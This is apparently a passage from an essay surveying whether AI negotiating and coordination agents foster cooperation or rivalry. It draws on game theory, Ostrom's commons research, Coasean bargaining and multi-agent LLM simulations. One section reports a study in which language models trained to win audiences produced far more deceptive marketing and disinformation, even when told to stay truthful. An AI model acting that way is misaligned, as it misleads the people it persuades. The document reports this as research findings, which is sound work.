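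Users may end up choosing selfish agents even if nobody sets out to build one. People tend to copy the strategies and models that earn the most and drop the others, which is called selection pressure. Free riders in the public goods game always earn more than contributors in the same group, so users who compare results will switch to agents that free ride, although everyone is worse off once they have all switched. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, selfish strategies took over larger groups in this way.

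How users define winning also matters. Suppose one agent earns its user £10 and leaves the other side with £10, while a harsher agent earns £8 and leaves the other side with £3. Users who want money will choose the first agent, but a league table that ranks agents by their margin over opponents will put the second on top. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists as an open question whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than those rewarded for absolute performance. Developers could test this by training otherwise identical agents under each kind of reward.

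There is already some evidence that training AI to win can make it less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences.

| Setting | Gain | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

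This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The figures are relative changes, so disinformation could still be rare after a 188.6% rise if it started from a low level. Real customers may also be less forgiving than simulated ones, because they can demand refunds and warn others.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

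Competition could remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to companies that let AI make faster and better decisions. States will feel the same pressure from rival states. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits might then resemble "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens.

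If this is right, even perfect coordination tools would not give people much bargaining power. Suppose the delegates of 10,000 workers can organise a strike in a minute. The workers have a lot to bargain with if the strike costs the employer £1 million a day. But if AI can replace them for an extra £10,000 a day, the employer will pay no more than that to end the strike, however well the workers coordinate.

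If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend more on the state just as it came to depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues see this as moving the problem from the economy to politics. In their milder scenario, people grow richer while losing influence, so rising living standards alone would not disprove their argument.

The argument assumes that AI can replace people in almost every role, and that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption about institutions is also doubtful as a general rule. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so governments can have other reasons to respond to their citizens.

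Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking how many major decisions companies leave mainly to AI. Labour's share of US GDP has been stable for over a century, so a large fall would support the first assumption. Testing the second would require evidence on whether governments do less of what people want as they rely less on people's work and taxes.

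### Why rivals may not slow down alone

A company or state that wanted to keep people in charge might have to accept a disadvantage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rivals. Each one's score is its own AI capability minus ψ times the other's, where ψ measures how much they care about the rivalry. If ψ is 1 and both have a capability of 10, each scores 0. If one slows to 8 to make its AI safer, it scores −2 and its rival scores 2. If both slow to 8, both still score 0 and have safer AI.

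This score leaves out safety, which almost guarantees the conclusion that rivals will neglect it. The justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a later one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly argues that a company may capture the whole market by speeding up while others hold back, but becomes obsolete if it holds back while they speed up.

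Financial trading shows how competition can push people out of decisions. Trading software has to act faster than its human overseers can, because slower firms lose out to rivals. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* summarises later studies, which concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

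A government can make all the companies in its territory slow down together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation sometimes works within a state but considers it much harder between states. The argument is therefore stronger for rival governments than for companies under the same regulator.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race to build generally intelligent AI is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, and that cooperation and deterrence can influence whether rivals race. If so, a government that was sure its rival would hold back should hold back too, which makes the situation more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. Tools that help rivals communicate and check each other's promises would then be valuable, but governments would also have to believe that winning the race is bad for them.

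### When competition helps

Optimists can reply that competition among agents also lowers prices and exposes bad agents. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of phone contracts, where many customers choose a plan that doesn't suit their usage and the companies profit from the mistake. An agent that compared every plan would remove much of that profit and give companies more reason to improve their products. The agents themselves may be cheap, since software costs almost nothing to copy, and users can drop those that get poor results.

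This is a good reply where sellers compete for buyers. If the ten suppliers compete by cutting prices instead of polishing bids, the buyer gains what the suppliers lose. The reply is weaker where the number of prizes is fixed, as in university admissions, because better agents can't create more places.

Lower search costs may not bring prices down everywhere either. Many economists expected the internet to make sellers charge similar prices for the same goods, but this mostly didn't happen. Shahidi and colleagues warn that sellers may respond to shopping agents with more confusing prices. If an agent's performance depends on computing power, people may also pay more for one when more is at stake, much as they do for a lawyer. Researchers could test whether competition is helping by following markets as buyers adopt agents. If it is, prices or sellers' profit margins should fall by more than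 buyers spend on their agents.

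## The view that scarcity and institutions decide the outcome

One view is that AI tools mostly amplify whatever behaviour people's surroundings already reward. Whether the tools spread cooperation, as optimists expect, or sharpen rivalry, as pessimists expect, would then depend on how much people have to spare and on the rules they live under. A village with secure water rights might use a monitoring tool to reassure its members that everyone is keeping to the rota, while a village down to its last well might use the same tool to catch and punish rivals.

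The idea about scarcity comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2023 that coercion suits scarcity and trust suits abundance. The idea about rules comes from Elinor Ostrom's work on how villages share pastures, forests and irrigation water. Neither was writing about AI coordination tools, so applying their ideas here is an extrapolation.

### Why trust needs slack

Ngo defines trust as "letting another agent do as they wish, without trying to control their behavior", in the belief that they will take your interests into account. The other agent may let you down, and whether you can absorb the loss depends on how much slack you have.

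Suppose a household lends a neighbour 20 sacks of grain in spring. Three times in four the neighbour returns 40 sacks by autumn, and otherwise returns nothing, so the household gets back 30 on average. But it needs 90 sacks to get through the winter. A household that started with 200 can absorb a default, while one that started with 100 would be left with 80 and go hungry. The poorer household should therefore refuse to lend, even though lending would make it richer on average. Ngo compares this to poker players who stay out of a profitable game because a loss would leave them with no money.

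If one person's misbehaviour could kill many people, the group will force that person to behave. Ngo thinks people in rich countries could safely trust others far more than they do, and that they hold back because their instincts date from a time when exile meant death. He approves of Scandinavia's comfortable prisons, which aim to rehabilitate. But he accepts that leniency towards shoplifters works only if someone pays for prevention and society can absorb the thefts in the meantime.

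A coordination tool could let the poorer household risk trusting its neighbour. If the neighbour had to put goods worth 15 sacks into automated escrow, the household would lose only 5 sacks in a default and still have 95. Tools can therefore create slack as well as amplify existing slack. But the household could also use a tool to watch the neighbour's field every hour and dictate when to plant. By Ngo's definition that is control, even if the neighbour repays in full.

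### Hardship, surplus and levels of scarcity

One critic answered that hunter-gatherers build trust under scarcity. They share food, look after each other's children and nurse each other through illness, and only a crisis shows who will help. On this account, surplus often brought coercion. Despotism, lasting inequality and large-scale war appeared where salmon and shellfish were plentiful, as in the Pacific Northwest, or where farmers had grain to spare.

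Ngo asked whether the point about hunter-gatherers differed much from saying that trust is riskier under scarcity. Help during a famine is good evidence of loyalty because the helper gives up so much. That does not explain the despots, so he distinguishes between levels of scarcity. A country may be one lost war away from ruin while it keeps its cities safe, and a city may protect its families. Coercion belongs only at the level that is in danger. He sees AI as a danger to civilisation as a whole, and thinks communities will deal with it best if their own members have enough slack to trust one another.

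This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If a rich kingdom conscripts its farmers, a defender of the theory can still say that the kingdom feared its neighbours. Anyone using the theory to predict the effect of an AI tool would have to name the relevant level in advance. American hospitals and insurers, for example, operate in one of the world's richest countries but still fight over bills, because what one side gains the other pays.

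Another critic argued that abundance makes the prizes bigger, so being first is worth more, and people who move fast and ignore long-term consequences beat those who don't. A rich group can also exile or imprison members whose work it doesn't need. Apparent trust in a rich society may be indifference, or faith that the police will make strangers behave. Scarcity, by contrast, can make people choose their partners carefully. Criminals often work with relatives and childhood friends because a betrayal would do so much damage.

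Surveys can't easily settle the matter. China scores high on surveys of trust, but people in more authoritarian cultures may consider someone trustworthy for being obedient. Ngo calls that an impoverished idea of trust. Experiments with real money avoid this problem because they record what people do.

### What people do when food is short

The clearest support for Ngo comes from Tanzania. In *The Material Basis for Cooperation*, Agneman, Falco and colleagues (2022) ran a trust game with villagers before and after the harvest. Each sender had 4,000 shillings and could pass none, half or all of it to an anonymous partner. The researchers tripled this amount, and the partner decided how to split it. Seven in ten households had run short of food before the harvest, and three in ten after it. Senders passed on an average of about 2,800 shillings before the harvest and 3,060 after it, a gap of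 about 8%. The gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for food shortages. As with the grain loan, people near subsistence risked less on other people.

Scarcity can also make people spiteful. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior*, compared herders in two parts of southern Namibia, where differences in the soil make grazing fairly good in one and very poor in the other. Their working paper, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), describes a game in which 120 herders played in pairs. Each player received 10 Namibian dollars and could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of the other's. In the area with poor grazing, 24 of 60 herders did so, compared with 14 of 60 in the better area.

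The other was a public goods game in groups of three. Herders gave 47% of their money where grazing was poor and 45% where it was better. Of the 38 people who had destroyed a partner's money, 37 also gave something to the common pot. The order of the games mattered more than the grazing. Herders who played the destruction game first gave an average of 3.86 dollars to the pot, while the others gave 5.30. If this carries over to daily life, a tool that ranks neighbours against each other might make them less generous when they next cooperate.

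Afghan farmers did not behave as one would expect from Ngo's argument. In *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, Bartoš visited the same farmers in spring, when food was scarce, and again after the harvest. In a game, one player held 10 units of money and could share them with a second player who had none. A third player could pay to fine the first for sharing too little. Sharing barely changed, averaging 2.9 units in spring and 3.1 after the harvest. But only 62% of the third players would fine someone who shared nothing in spring, compared with 94% after the harvest.

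The farmers did not punish more when food was short, as they should have done if coercion suits scarcity. Bartoš suggests that leniency protects people who have too little to share, and cites historical cases, collected by Ostrom, of villages that during shortages lowered their fines for breaking water rules. Ngo could reply that his argument concerns misbehaviour that endangers others, and keeping 10 units in a game endangers nobody. Even so, the result counts against any simple rule that hungry people become harsher.

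The effect of scarcity may depend on how much other people cooperate. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Scarcity and Cooperation*, gave 60 Chinese students either about one token or about ten in a side task, to make them feel poor or rich. Between rounds of that task, the students played a public goods game with three others. When 70% of the other players contributed, students who felt poor contributed 58% of the time and students who felt rich 39%. When only 30% of the others contributed, both groups did so about 22% of the time. In this experiment, scarcity increased cooperation only when cooperation was already common. The students were short of tokens, though, and a shortage of food may affect people differently.

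*Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, a review by Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024), proposes that people cooperate more under scarcity if cooperating helps them get back what they lack. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, people who mainly missed company were more willing to cooperate and to stay at home to shorten the lockdown for everyone. People who mainly missed their freedom were less willing, since they wanted to stop staying at home. On this account, a tool used to organise a village to repair its only pump should work well in a drought, while one used to ask households to give up water for a distant benefit should work less well.

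Plenty can also make people less willing to help. In experiments with 510 people, Vogel, Priestley and colleagues interrupted a film with chances to earn money, either for the viewer or for a stranger, by doing a short physical task (*Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments*). Viewers were more willing to take a given chance when most of the other offers were poor, and this difference was larger when the money went to the stranger. None of the participants were hungry, and the result concerns opportunity cost, meaning what people give up when they stop to help. An AI assistant that filled a person's day with attractive offers would increase what that person gives up by helping.

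### Ten agents and a lake

AI agents can respond to scarcity differently from people. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), language models played ten villagers who fish in a shared lake and must eat a fixed amount each round. The lake holds up to 300 fish and replenishes fastest when half full. At that level, a harsh lake (regrowth rate 0.2) produces 15 new fish a round, or 1.5 per villager, while a rich lake (regrowth rate 0.6) produces 45, or 4.5 per villager.

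Each agent chose how hard to fish and could punish another agent by reducing its wealth. Each also saw how the others were doing, proposed a policy for the village and voted on the proposals. Gupta and colleagues did not give the agents a formula linking their actions to their payoffs. They started some agents with altruistic instructions, such as to preserve the lake for future generations, and others with selfish ones, such as to take as much as possible before others did. A run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved or after 50 rounds.

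In the harsh lake, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer when they started out altruistic. Smaller models collapsed early whether they started out altruistic or selfish. In the rich lake, some altruistic groups of smaller models starved because they caught too little, and selfish groups often lasted longer. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit there, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually stopped at around round 30. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival in the rich lake, and the mix of altruistic and selfish agents explained 2%. This counts against the view that surroundings decide the outcome, since agents in identical surroundings did very differently.

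The village's institutions mattered too. In a further test with three models, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about successful peers, or both.

| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither copy successful peers nor vote | 16.2 |
| Copy successful peers only | 17.6 |
| Vote on a shared policy only | 27.1 |

Selfish groups that could only vote lasted 38.2 rounds, and sometimes did better than groups that could also copy their peers. This fits the pessimists' worry that people will copy whichever agents win, because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the lake is empty. It also suggests that a simple voting rule can help even agents that start out selfish. But the rule did not work for every model. With voting alone, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds and the other two models averaged 32.3.

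The simulation provides less evidence about whether coercion suits scarcity. Gupta and colleagues also tested simple agents that followed fixed rules. Stronger punishment generally helped these agents survive when the regrowth rate was between 0.25 and 0.75, a range that excludes the harsh lake. Altruistic groups did best in the harsh lake, but the paper is inconsistent about a possible reason. Its text describes altruists as more willing to punish, but its list of settings gives them a 0–10% chance of punishing a violation, compared with 40–50% for selfish agents. The simulated village also had only ten members, so the results provide little evidence about societies of thousands.

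### What stays scarce when goods are plentiful

AI could make many goods cheap and still leave people competing hard for others. Ngo himself mentions that housing and university remain too expensive for many people in rich societies. Suppose 100 families want the ten houses beside a lake, and each house sells for £500,000. If AI doubles everyone's income and the families spend the same share of it on housing, the houses will sell for £1 million, and 90 families will still not get one. Positional goods, such as first place in a ranking, also stay scarce however much else is produced, and so does political power, since a country has only one government.

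AI also creates new scarcities. If more computing power makes an AI delegate negotiate better, each side in a dispute will want more of it than the other, however cheap it becomes. Human attention also becomes scarcer relative to the demands on it. An employer that receives too many AI-written job applications to read can use AI to sort them, but applicants will then compete to have theirs among the few that a manager reads personally.

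The Namibian herders cooperated in a game where contributions made the group richer, but many turned spiteful in a game where they could gain only an advantage over the other player. Prediger and colleagues think people may switch between these attitudes depending on whether joint gains are possible. If so, a society's total wealth is a poor guide to how its members will use AI tools. A better guide would be how much of what they want can be produced in greater quantity.

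### Ostrom's eight principles

Good rules can stop people from destroying a scarce resource even when they can't make more of it. *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom's Nobel lecture (2009), used studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world to challenge the belief that governments always manage such resources better than their users. In 1990 she had proposed eight design principles that lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tend to have in common. The table lists them in plain words, with a judgement of how AI tools might affect each.

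| Principle | What an AI tool could supply | What it could weaken or leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Maps and a register of users | Cannot settle who deserves to belong |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Forecasts and rules tailored to each place | Could weaken this if one supplier sells the same rules everywhere |
| A say for users in changing the rules | Summaries of everyone's views | Could weaken this if delegates vote and their users stop paying attention |
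| Monitoring of the resource and its users, by people who answer to the users | Constant, cheap observation | Does not make the monitor answerable to users |
| Penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences | A reliable record of offences | Could weaken this by leaving no room for mercy |
| Cheap, local ways to settle disputes | Quick rulings on simple cases | Could weaken this if losers don't accept a machine's ruling |
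| Government recognition of users' right to organise | Help with legal paperwork | Leaves it untouched, since only the state can grant it |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Fast communication between layers | Could weaken local layers by bypassing them |

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and found the principles well supported. They also split three of the principles in two, for example by separating the boundaries of the resource from the boundaries of the group that uses it. Most of the evidence comes from communities managing natural resources such as forests and fisheries. It can't prove that adopting such rules makes a group cooperate, because groups that already cooperate well may be better at creating them.

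The Namibian herders live under several of these principles. A traditional authority allocates their grazing land, and associations of local users decide who may draw water. National law recognises both powers. Migrants must ask permission to settle, even though most are relatives of residents. Prediger and colleagues report that 11 of 13 farmers in the dry area said their first choice would be to stay on their assigned land if their usual grazing were nearly exhausted. The herders also maintain their water supply together and watch each other's animals.

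Prediger and colleagues suggest that this long tradition of joint management may explain why giving held up where grazing was poor. Their study can't confirm this because both areas have the same institutions. A test would have to compare herders with equally poor grazing but different rules. An AI tool could help the water associations by tracking water levels and predicting which pastures will fail, but it could not give them the authority to turn a newcomer away, which comes from the law and their neighbours' acceptance.

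A tool could easily get the details of penalties wrong. Software can apply a rising scale of fines more consistently than any village official. But the Afghan farmers, and the villages that lowered their fines in dry years, adjusted punishment to what people could bear. An automated contract that fined a farmer the same amount in a drought as in a good year would probably be less fair. Its designers could add a drought clause, but they would have to foresee the drought or let someone waive the fine.

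### Groups made of groups

Ostrom's final principle deals most directly with scale. Large systems that last tend to be nested. Small groups run local affairs and send representatives to larger bodies, which handle what the small groups can't. For example, farmers on one ditch divide its water themselves, while a district council divides the river among the ditches.

Suppose 10,000 farmers along a river formed 500 groups of 20. Each group would send one representative to a district council of 25, and each of the 20 districts would send one to a council for the whole river. If everyone in each body had to know everyone else in it, the system would contain about 101,000 relationships, compared with nearly 50 million if all 10,000 farmers had to know each other. A farmer who took too much water would face 19 neighbours who can see the ditch, and a district that took too much would face the 19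 other districts.

Nesting turns a problem among thousands of strangers into a series of problems among about 20 parties, few enough to recognise each other and remember what happened last year. The temptation to free ride remains, since a district can still gain by taking more than its share. Nesting also offers a practical way to apply Ngo's levels of scarcity. If the whole river is running dry, the top council can impose strict limits on each district while farmers on a ditch still decide among themselves whose field gets water first.

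The usual weak point is the representative, who may misreport what the group wants or make a deal that the group won't honour. AI tools could help by letting all 20 farmers follow the council's negotiations and see how their representative voted. Krier's scheme would instead have 10,000 people's agents report straight to one coalition. That would be faster than passing messages through two councils, but the farmers would have less reason to meet in the small group on the ditch, where neighbours notice a broken gate or learn that someone is too ill to take a turn clearing the channel.

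## Whether cheap bargaining works with many parties

Even if AI agents could carry offers among those 10,000 people for free, two obstacles to a deal would remain. People hide how little they would accept so they can ask for more, and they stay out of agreements so others will pay. Economists have studied both problems for decades, mostly as objections to Coase's idea that people who can bargain freely will make every deal worth making.

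### When everyone has to agree

Suppose a developer needs the consent of all n residents of a street to put up a building. Each resident would bear a cost that only they know, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer can afford to pay 0.6 per resident. The average cost is 0.5, so the deal is worth making on average.

If the developer offers everyone 0.6, each resident accepts with probability 0.6. Two residents both accept with probability 0.36, and ten all accept with probability 0.006. One resident with a cost of 0.7 can block a building that would benefit all the others.

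A cleverer scheme does slightly better. Software asks two residents for their costs, approves the building if the two figures add up to 0.9 or less, and pays each resident 0.9 minus the other's figure. Suppose Ana's cost is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.65. Ben would refuse an offer of 0.6, but under this scheme he gets 0.70 and Ana gets 0.25, so both come out ahead. Neither has a reason to lie, because their own figure affects only whether the deal happens, not how much they receive. When the building goes ahead, the payments average 1.2 in total, which is what the developer can afford. The chance of a deal is still only 0.41, the highest that any voluntary scheme with this average budget can achieve with two residents.

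| Residents | Chance that the deal is worth making | Chance that all accept 0.6 | Best chance under any voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

As the group grows, the deal becomes almost certain to be worth making but also almost certain to fail, because residents with low costs can claim high ones. In a small group this is risky, since the claim may prevent the deal. Among 100 residents, one person's claim hardly affects the outcome, so the scheme has to pay nearly everyone as much as it would pay someone whose cost really is close to 1. That person will refuse anything less than about 1, so the scheme needs about 1 per resident, but the developer has only 0.6.

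In this example, payments that keep everyone honest and willing must average at least twice the residents' true costs. With 0.6 to spend per resident, a scheme can approve the building only when costs average 0.3 or less. An average that low occurs by chance fairly often with two residents, but almost never with a hundred.

In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider proposals that need everyone's agreement, where each person's gain or loss is private and independent of other people's. They prove that, under very mild conditions, the probability that the group accepts a worthwhile proposal goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that accepting is efficient.

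AI delegates would not change any number in the table, which already assumes that communication is free. A loyal delegate might even hide its user's true figure better than the user would. In a survey of sixty years of argument over Coase's theorem, Medema (2020) calls private information "deadly" to the theorem and notes that some of its staunchest defenders agree.

### Neighbours who know each other's business

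Real neighbours know something about each other's costs, so the assumption that costs are independent may seem too strong. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) relaxes it, so that people may know a lot about those nearby but little about those further away. The paper considers anonymous schemes, which count how many people gave each answer and ignore who gave it. As the group grows, the outcome of these schemes stops depending on what anyone wants. Either almost nothing changes, or the change leaves some people worse off against their will.

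Lehrer and Neeman's most striking real case is American oil. Owners above the same oilfield generally agree that running it as a single unit, or "unitising" it, is more efficient than drilling separately. But the paper cites research showing that in 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were not fully unitised.

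Other economists have found a way around the problem in theory. If one person's preferences give even a slight clue to another's, a designer can use carefully chosen bets to make lying unprofitable. For instance, a resident who claims to suffer terribly from noise might lose money if the people next door report hardly any. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that this would work in a large group, because the designer would need to know what each person believes about everyone else, and keeping track of all this would take too much work.

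Software could make the record-keeping far easier, so this may be the best chance for AI to weaken the theorem's conclusion. The method would still need reliable information about people's beliefs, and residents would have to accept bets that could cost them money when a neighbour gave an unusual answer.

### Honest refusals and holdouts

Deals among many people can also fail when everyone's costs are public. Suppose ten residents each have a known cost of 0.5 and the developer has 6 to spend. If nine sign for 0.5 each, the developer has 1.5 left, and the tenth can demand all of it. Each resident would therefore rather wait and sign last. Software could solve this version of the problem by setting the same price for all ten contracts and making them take effect together or not at all.

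Software can't identify who is holding out when only the residents know how much a project would harm them. A resident who asks for 0.9 in compensation may be bluffing, or may work nights and need to sleep during construction. Rejecting high requests overrides people with real objections, but granting them gives everyone else a reason to ask for more.

Coase thought this kind of bargaining was unimportant. In Medema's paraphrase of his view, people who find a $100 bill on the pavement will not tear it up while arguing over how to share it. Robert Cooter argued that there is about as good a case for a "Hobbes theorem", in which people never agree how to divide the gains. Actual bargaining falls somewhere in between, but judging by the oilfields, owners can fail to agree for decades even when a great deal of money is at stake.

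Easier communication also makes it easier to profit from threats. If developers have the right to build, someone with no intention of building can announce a hideous tower and wait for the neighbours to pay them to cancel it. Today, collecting £2 from each of 10,000 people is too much trouble. If AI agents could do it in a second, the threat would be worth £20,000. Clear limits on who may build what would prevent this, but somebody has to set them before the bargaining starts.

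### What Krier's bargaining club gives up

In Krier's bargaining club, the common price is supposed to leave members no reason to exaggerate their private minimums. Whether it does depends on how the software uses those minimums to set the price.

Suppose three members enter minimum prices of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the developer can pay each of them 0.6. The lowest price all three will accept is 0.4. If the third member had entered 0.55 instead, everyone would have received 0.55, so the member whose minimum sets the price can gain by exaggerating it. Even if all members are honest, the club can make a deal only when nobody's minimum is above 0.6. For ten members, the probability of this is again 0.006.

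The club could instead pay everyone the average of the minimums. Ten honest members whose minimums average 0.5 would then get their deal, but a member with a cost of 0.9 would lose 0.4. If the club paid each member their own minimum, nobody would lose, but everyone would have a reason to exaggerate it.

Krier's tax on declared values discourages exaggeration, but it falls on honest members too. An honest member whose cost is 0.9 pays nine times as much tax as one whose cost is 0.1. If members owe the tax even when no deal happens, they lose the right to keep what they have for free, which is part of what the theorem means by a voluntary deal.

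He goes further in two other proposals. The votes of members who keep naming extreme prices might count for less, and a coalition that blocks a project would have to reimburse the people who would have gained from it. Under these rules, a resident can lose the view without agreeing to it, or have to pay to keep it. The club therefore avoids the theorem only by giving up unanimity.

*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) finds that some ways of assigning property rights allow an efficient voluntary solution to public good problems, while others need slight coercion to get people to take part. So the choice of starting rights, which Krier leaves to courts and democratic politics, can decide whether voluntary bargaining works.

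### Staying out and letting others pay

Bargaining schemes usually assume that everyone concerned takes part. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, point out that many earlier schemes for funding public goods made this assumption, and that several fail when people can choose not to participate.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages. People first decide separately whether to take part, and then those who take part bargain perfectly. Their argument extends Olson's earlier pessimism about large groups to cases where bargaining takes no time, effort or money.

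*International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment* (Hong and Karp, 2012) analyses a closely related game about climate treaties. The same game could describe ten towns around a polluted lake. Each town can clean up its own waste at a cost of 3.2, and each clean-up is worth 1 to every town. No town would clean up alone, because it would pay 3.2 for a benefit of 1. If all ten clean up, each gains 10 − 3.2 = 6.8.

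Now suppose each town can choose whether to join an agreement whose members do whatever is best for them as a group. If only three towns joined, they would do nothing, since each would pay 3.2 for a benefit of 3, but four would clean up.

| Towns that join | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.8 | none left outside |

A fifth town would gain 1.8 by joining but 4 by staying out, so it stays out. A member of a group of four will not leave, because the other three would then stop cooperating. The agreement therefore settles at four towns, which achieve 40% of the possible gain for the whole lake.

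Even this is optimistic, because every town would rather be one of the six outsiders. If the towns can't settle who joins, each may in effect leave it to chance. In Hong and Karp's model, each town then joins with the probability that makes joining and staying out equally attractive. For ten towns this is about 17%, and the chance that at least four join is 7%. With twenty towns, that chance falls to 4%. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, similarly summarises Dixit and Olson as finding that an efficient outcome becomes less likely as the number of people rises.

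However, Hong and Karp find that most towns may join if cleaning up costs a town only slightly more than it gains from its own clean-up. If the cost were 1.1 instead of 3.2, the chance that enough towns join for the agreement to work would rise from 7% to 92%, partly because two members would now be enough. AI that made the clean-up cheaper might therefore do more for the lake than AI that made the negotiations cheaper.

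Dixit and Olson's model also has a fully efficient outcome, but even very small transaction costs can destroy it. AI tools may cut these costs to almost nothing but can't eliminate them, because someone still has to instruct the agent and trust it with private information.

### Can tools bring the outsiders in?

One way to keep towns from staying out is an agreement that takes effect only if all ten sign. If the towns believe that condition, each signs, because it would lose 6.8 by staying out. But if nine sign, they can still gain 5.8 each by going ahead without the tenth, and the tenth knows this. An AI agent that could bind itself not to go ahead would make the condition believable. Requiring every signature would still bring back the problem of unanimity, because the agreement fails if one town has an unusually high private cost.

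In Okada's more hopeful model, players renegotiate any contract that leaves somebody out. Everyone can eventually join an efficient agreement this way, and AI agents could make repeated renegotiation take less time and effort. But this works only if the outsiders expect the talks to continue, and a town that has already paid for its clean-up has little left to bargain with.

Critics of Dixit and Olson say that staying out works only because nobody can exclude outsiders from a clean lake. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, answer with an example where outsiders can be excluded. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a basic one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable equally, each gains 8.

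If one family refuses to take part, the other does best to buy the basic cable and sell access for 10. The buyer then gains 5 and the family that refused gains 10. Refusing therefore beats sharing, unless both families refuse and neither gets a cable. Being able to exclude people doesn't solve the problem if the owner profits from selling them access later. But in Ellingsen and Paltseva's larger model, a bigger population never makes the group of founders smaller or the good worse, because there are more latecomers to charge. Shared goods with paid access should therefore survive growth better than clean air does.

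*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly with more players. This is encouraging for large groups. Letting players talk before they decided whether to take part did little to help, so tools that only carry messages may not help much either.

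How a group sets its terms may matter more. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) reports experiments in which coalitions that asked less of their members did not attract more members. But efficiency rose substantially when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound everyone. Software could easily run this rule for thousands of people, but in a group that large someone will probably propose zero.

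### When AI agents try to barter

Imas and Krishnan tested whether language-model agents could trade with each other without money. Each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. It could take one action per round and succeeded if it got the good it wanted.

Barter is difficult even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a farmer with apples wants eggs, a farmer with eggs wants a toothbrush, and a shopkeeper with a toothbrush wants apples. No two of them can make a swap that satisfies both, but a three-way exchange would satisfy them all. With money, each can sell what they have and buy what they want.

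| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Barter | Worked in very small groups; under half of trades succeeded by 8 to 12 agents |
| Central planner | Slightly better |
| Credit and IOUs | Some more trades, but no arrangement that worked as the group grew |
| Exchange with money, bids and offers | All trades succeeded |

The agents could explain in conversation why money would be useful, yet they never began to use their IOUs as money. As the market grew, the exchange also needed far fewer messages than bargaining in pairs. With eight agents, it received 23 messages and sent 23. Its workload rises roughly in line with the number of agents, while the number of possible pairs rises with the square of that number, from 28 among eight agents to 66 among twelve.

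The result is weaker evidence against barter than it first appears, because the planner's failure probably reflects the models and the set-up rather than a lasting limit. If everyone's wants can be satisfied, as they were on the exchange, a planner who knows them all can find the trades with a short computer program that follows a chain from each agent to the owner of the good it wants until the chain closes. Stronger agents that write and run code might well succeed.

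The agents' task in the exchange was also easy. Imas and Krishnan built the exchange themselves, and its prices stayed fixed in the eight-agent run. They note that real markets would have shortages of cash and unequal computing power. Each trade involved private goods, so no third party could veto it or benefit from it without paying. A more useful test would give hundreds of current agents private costs and a shared good, and let some of them refuse to take part.

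### Prices, majorities and compulsion

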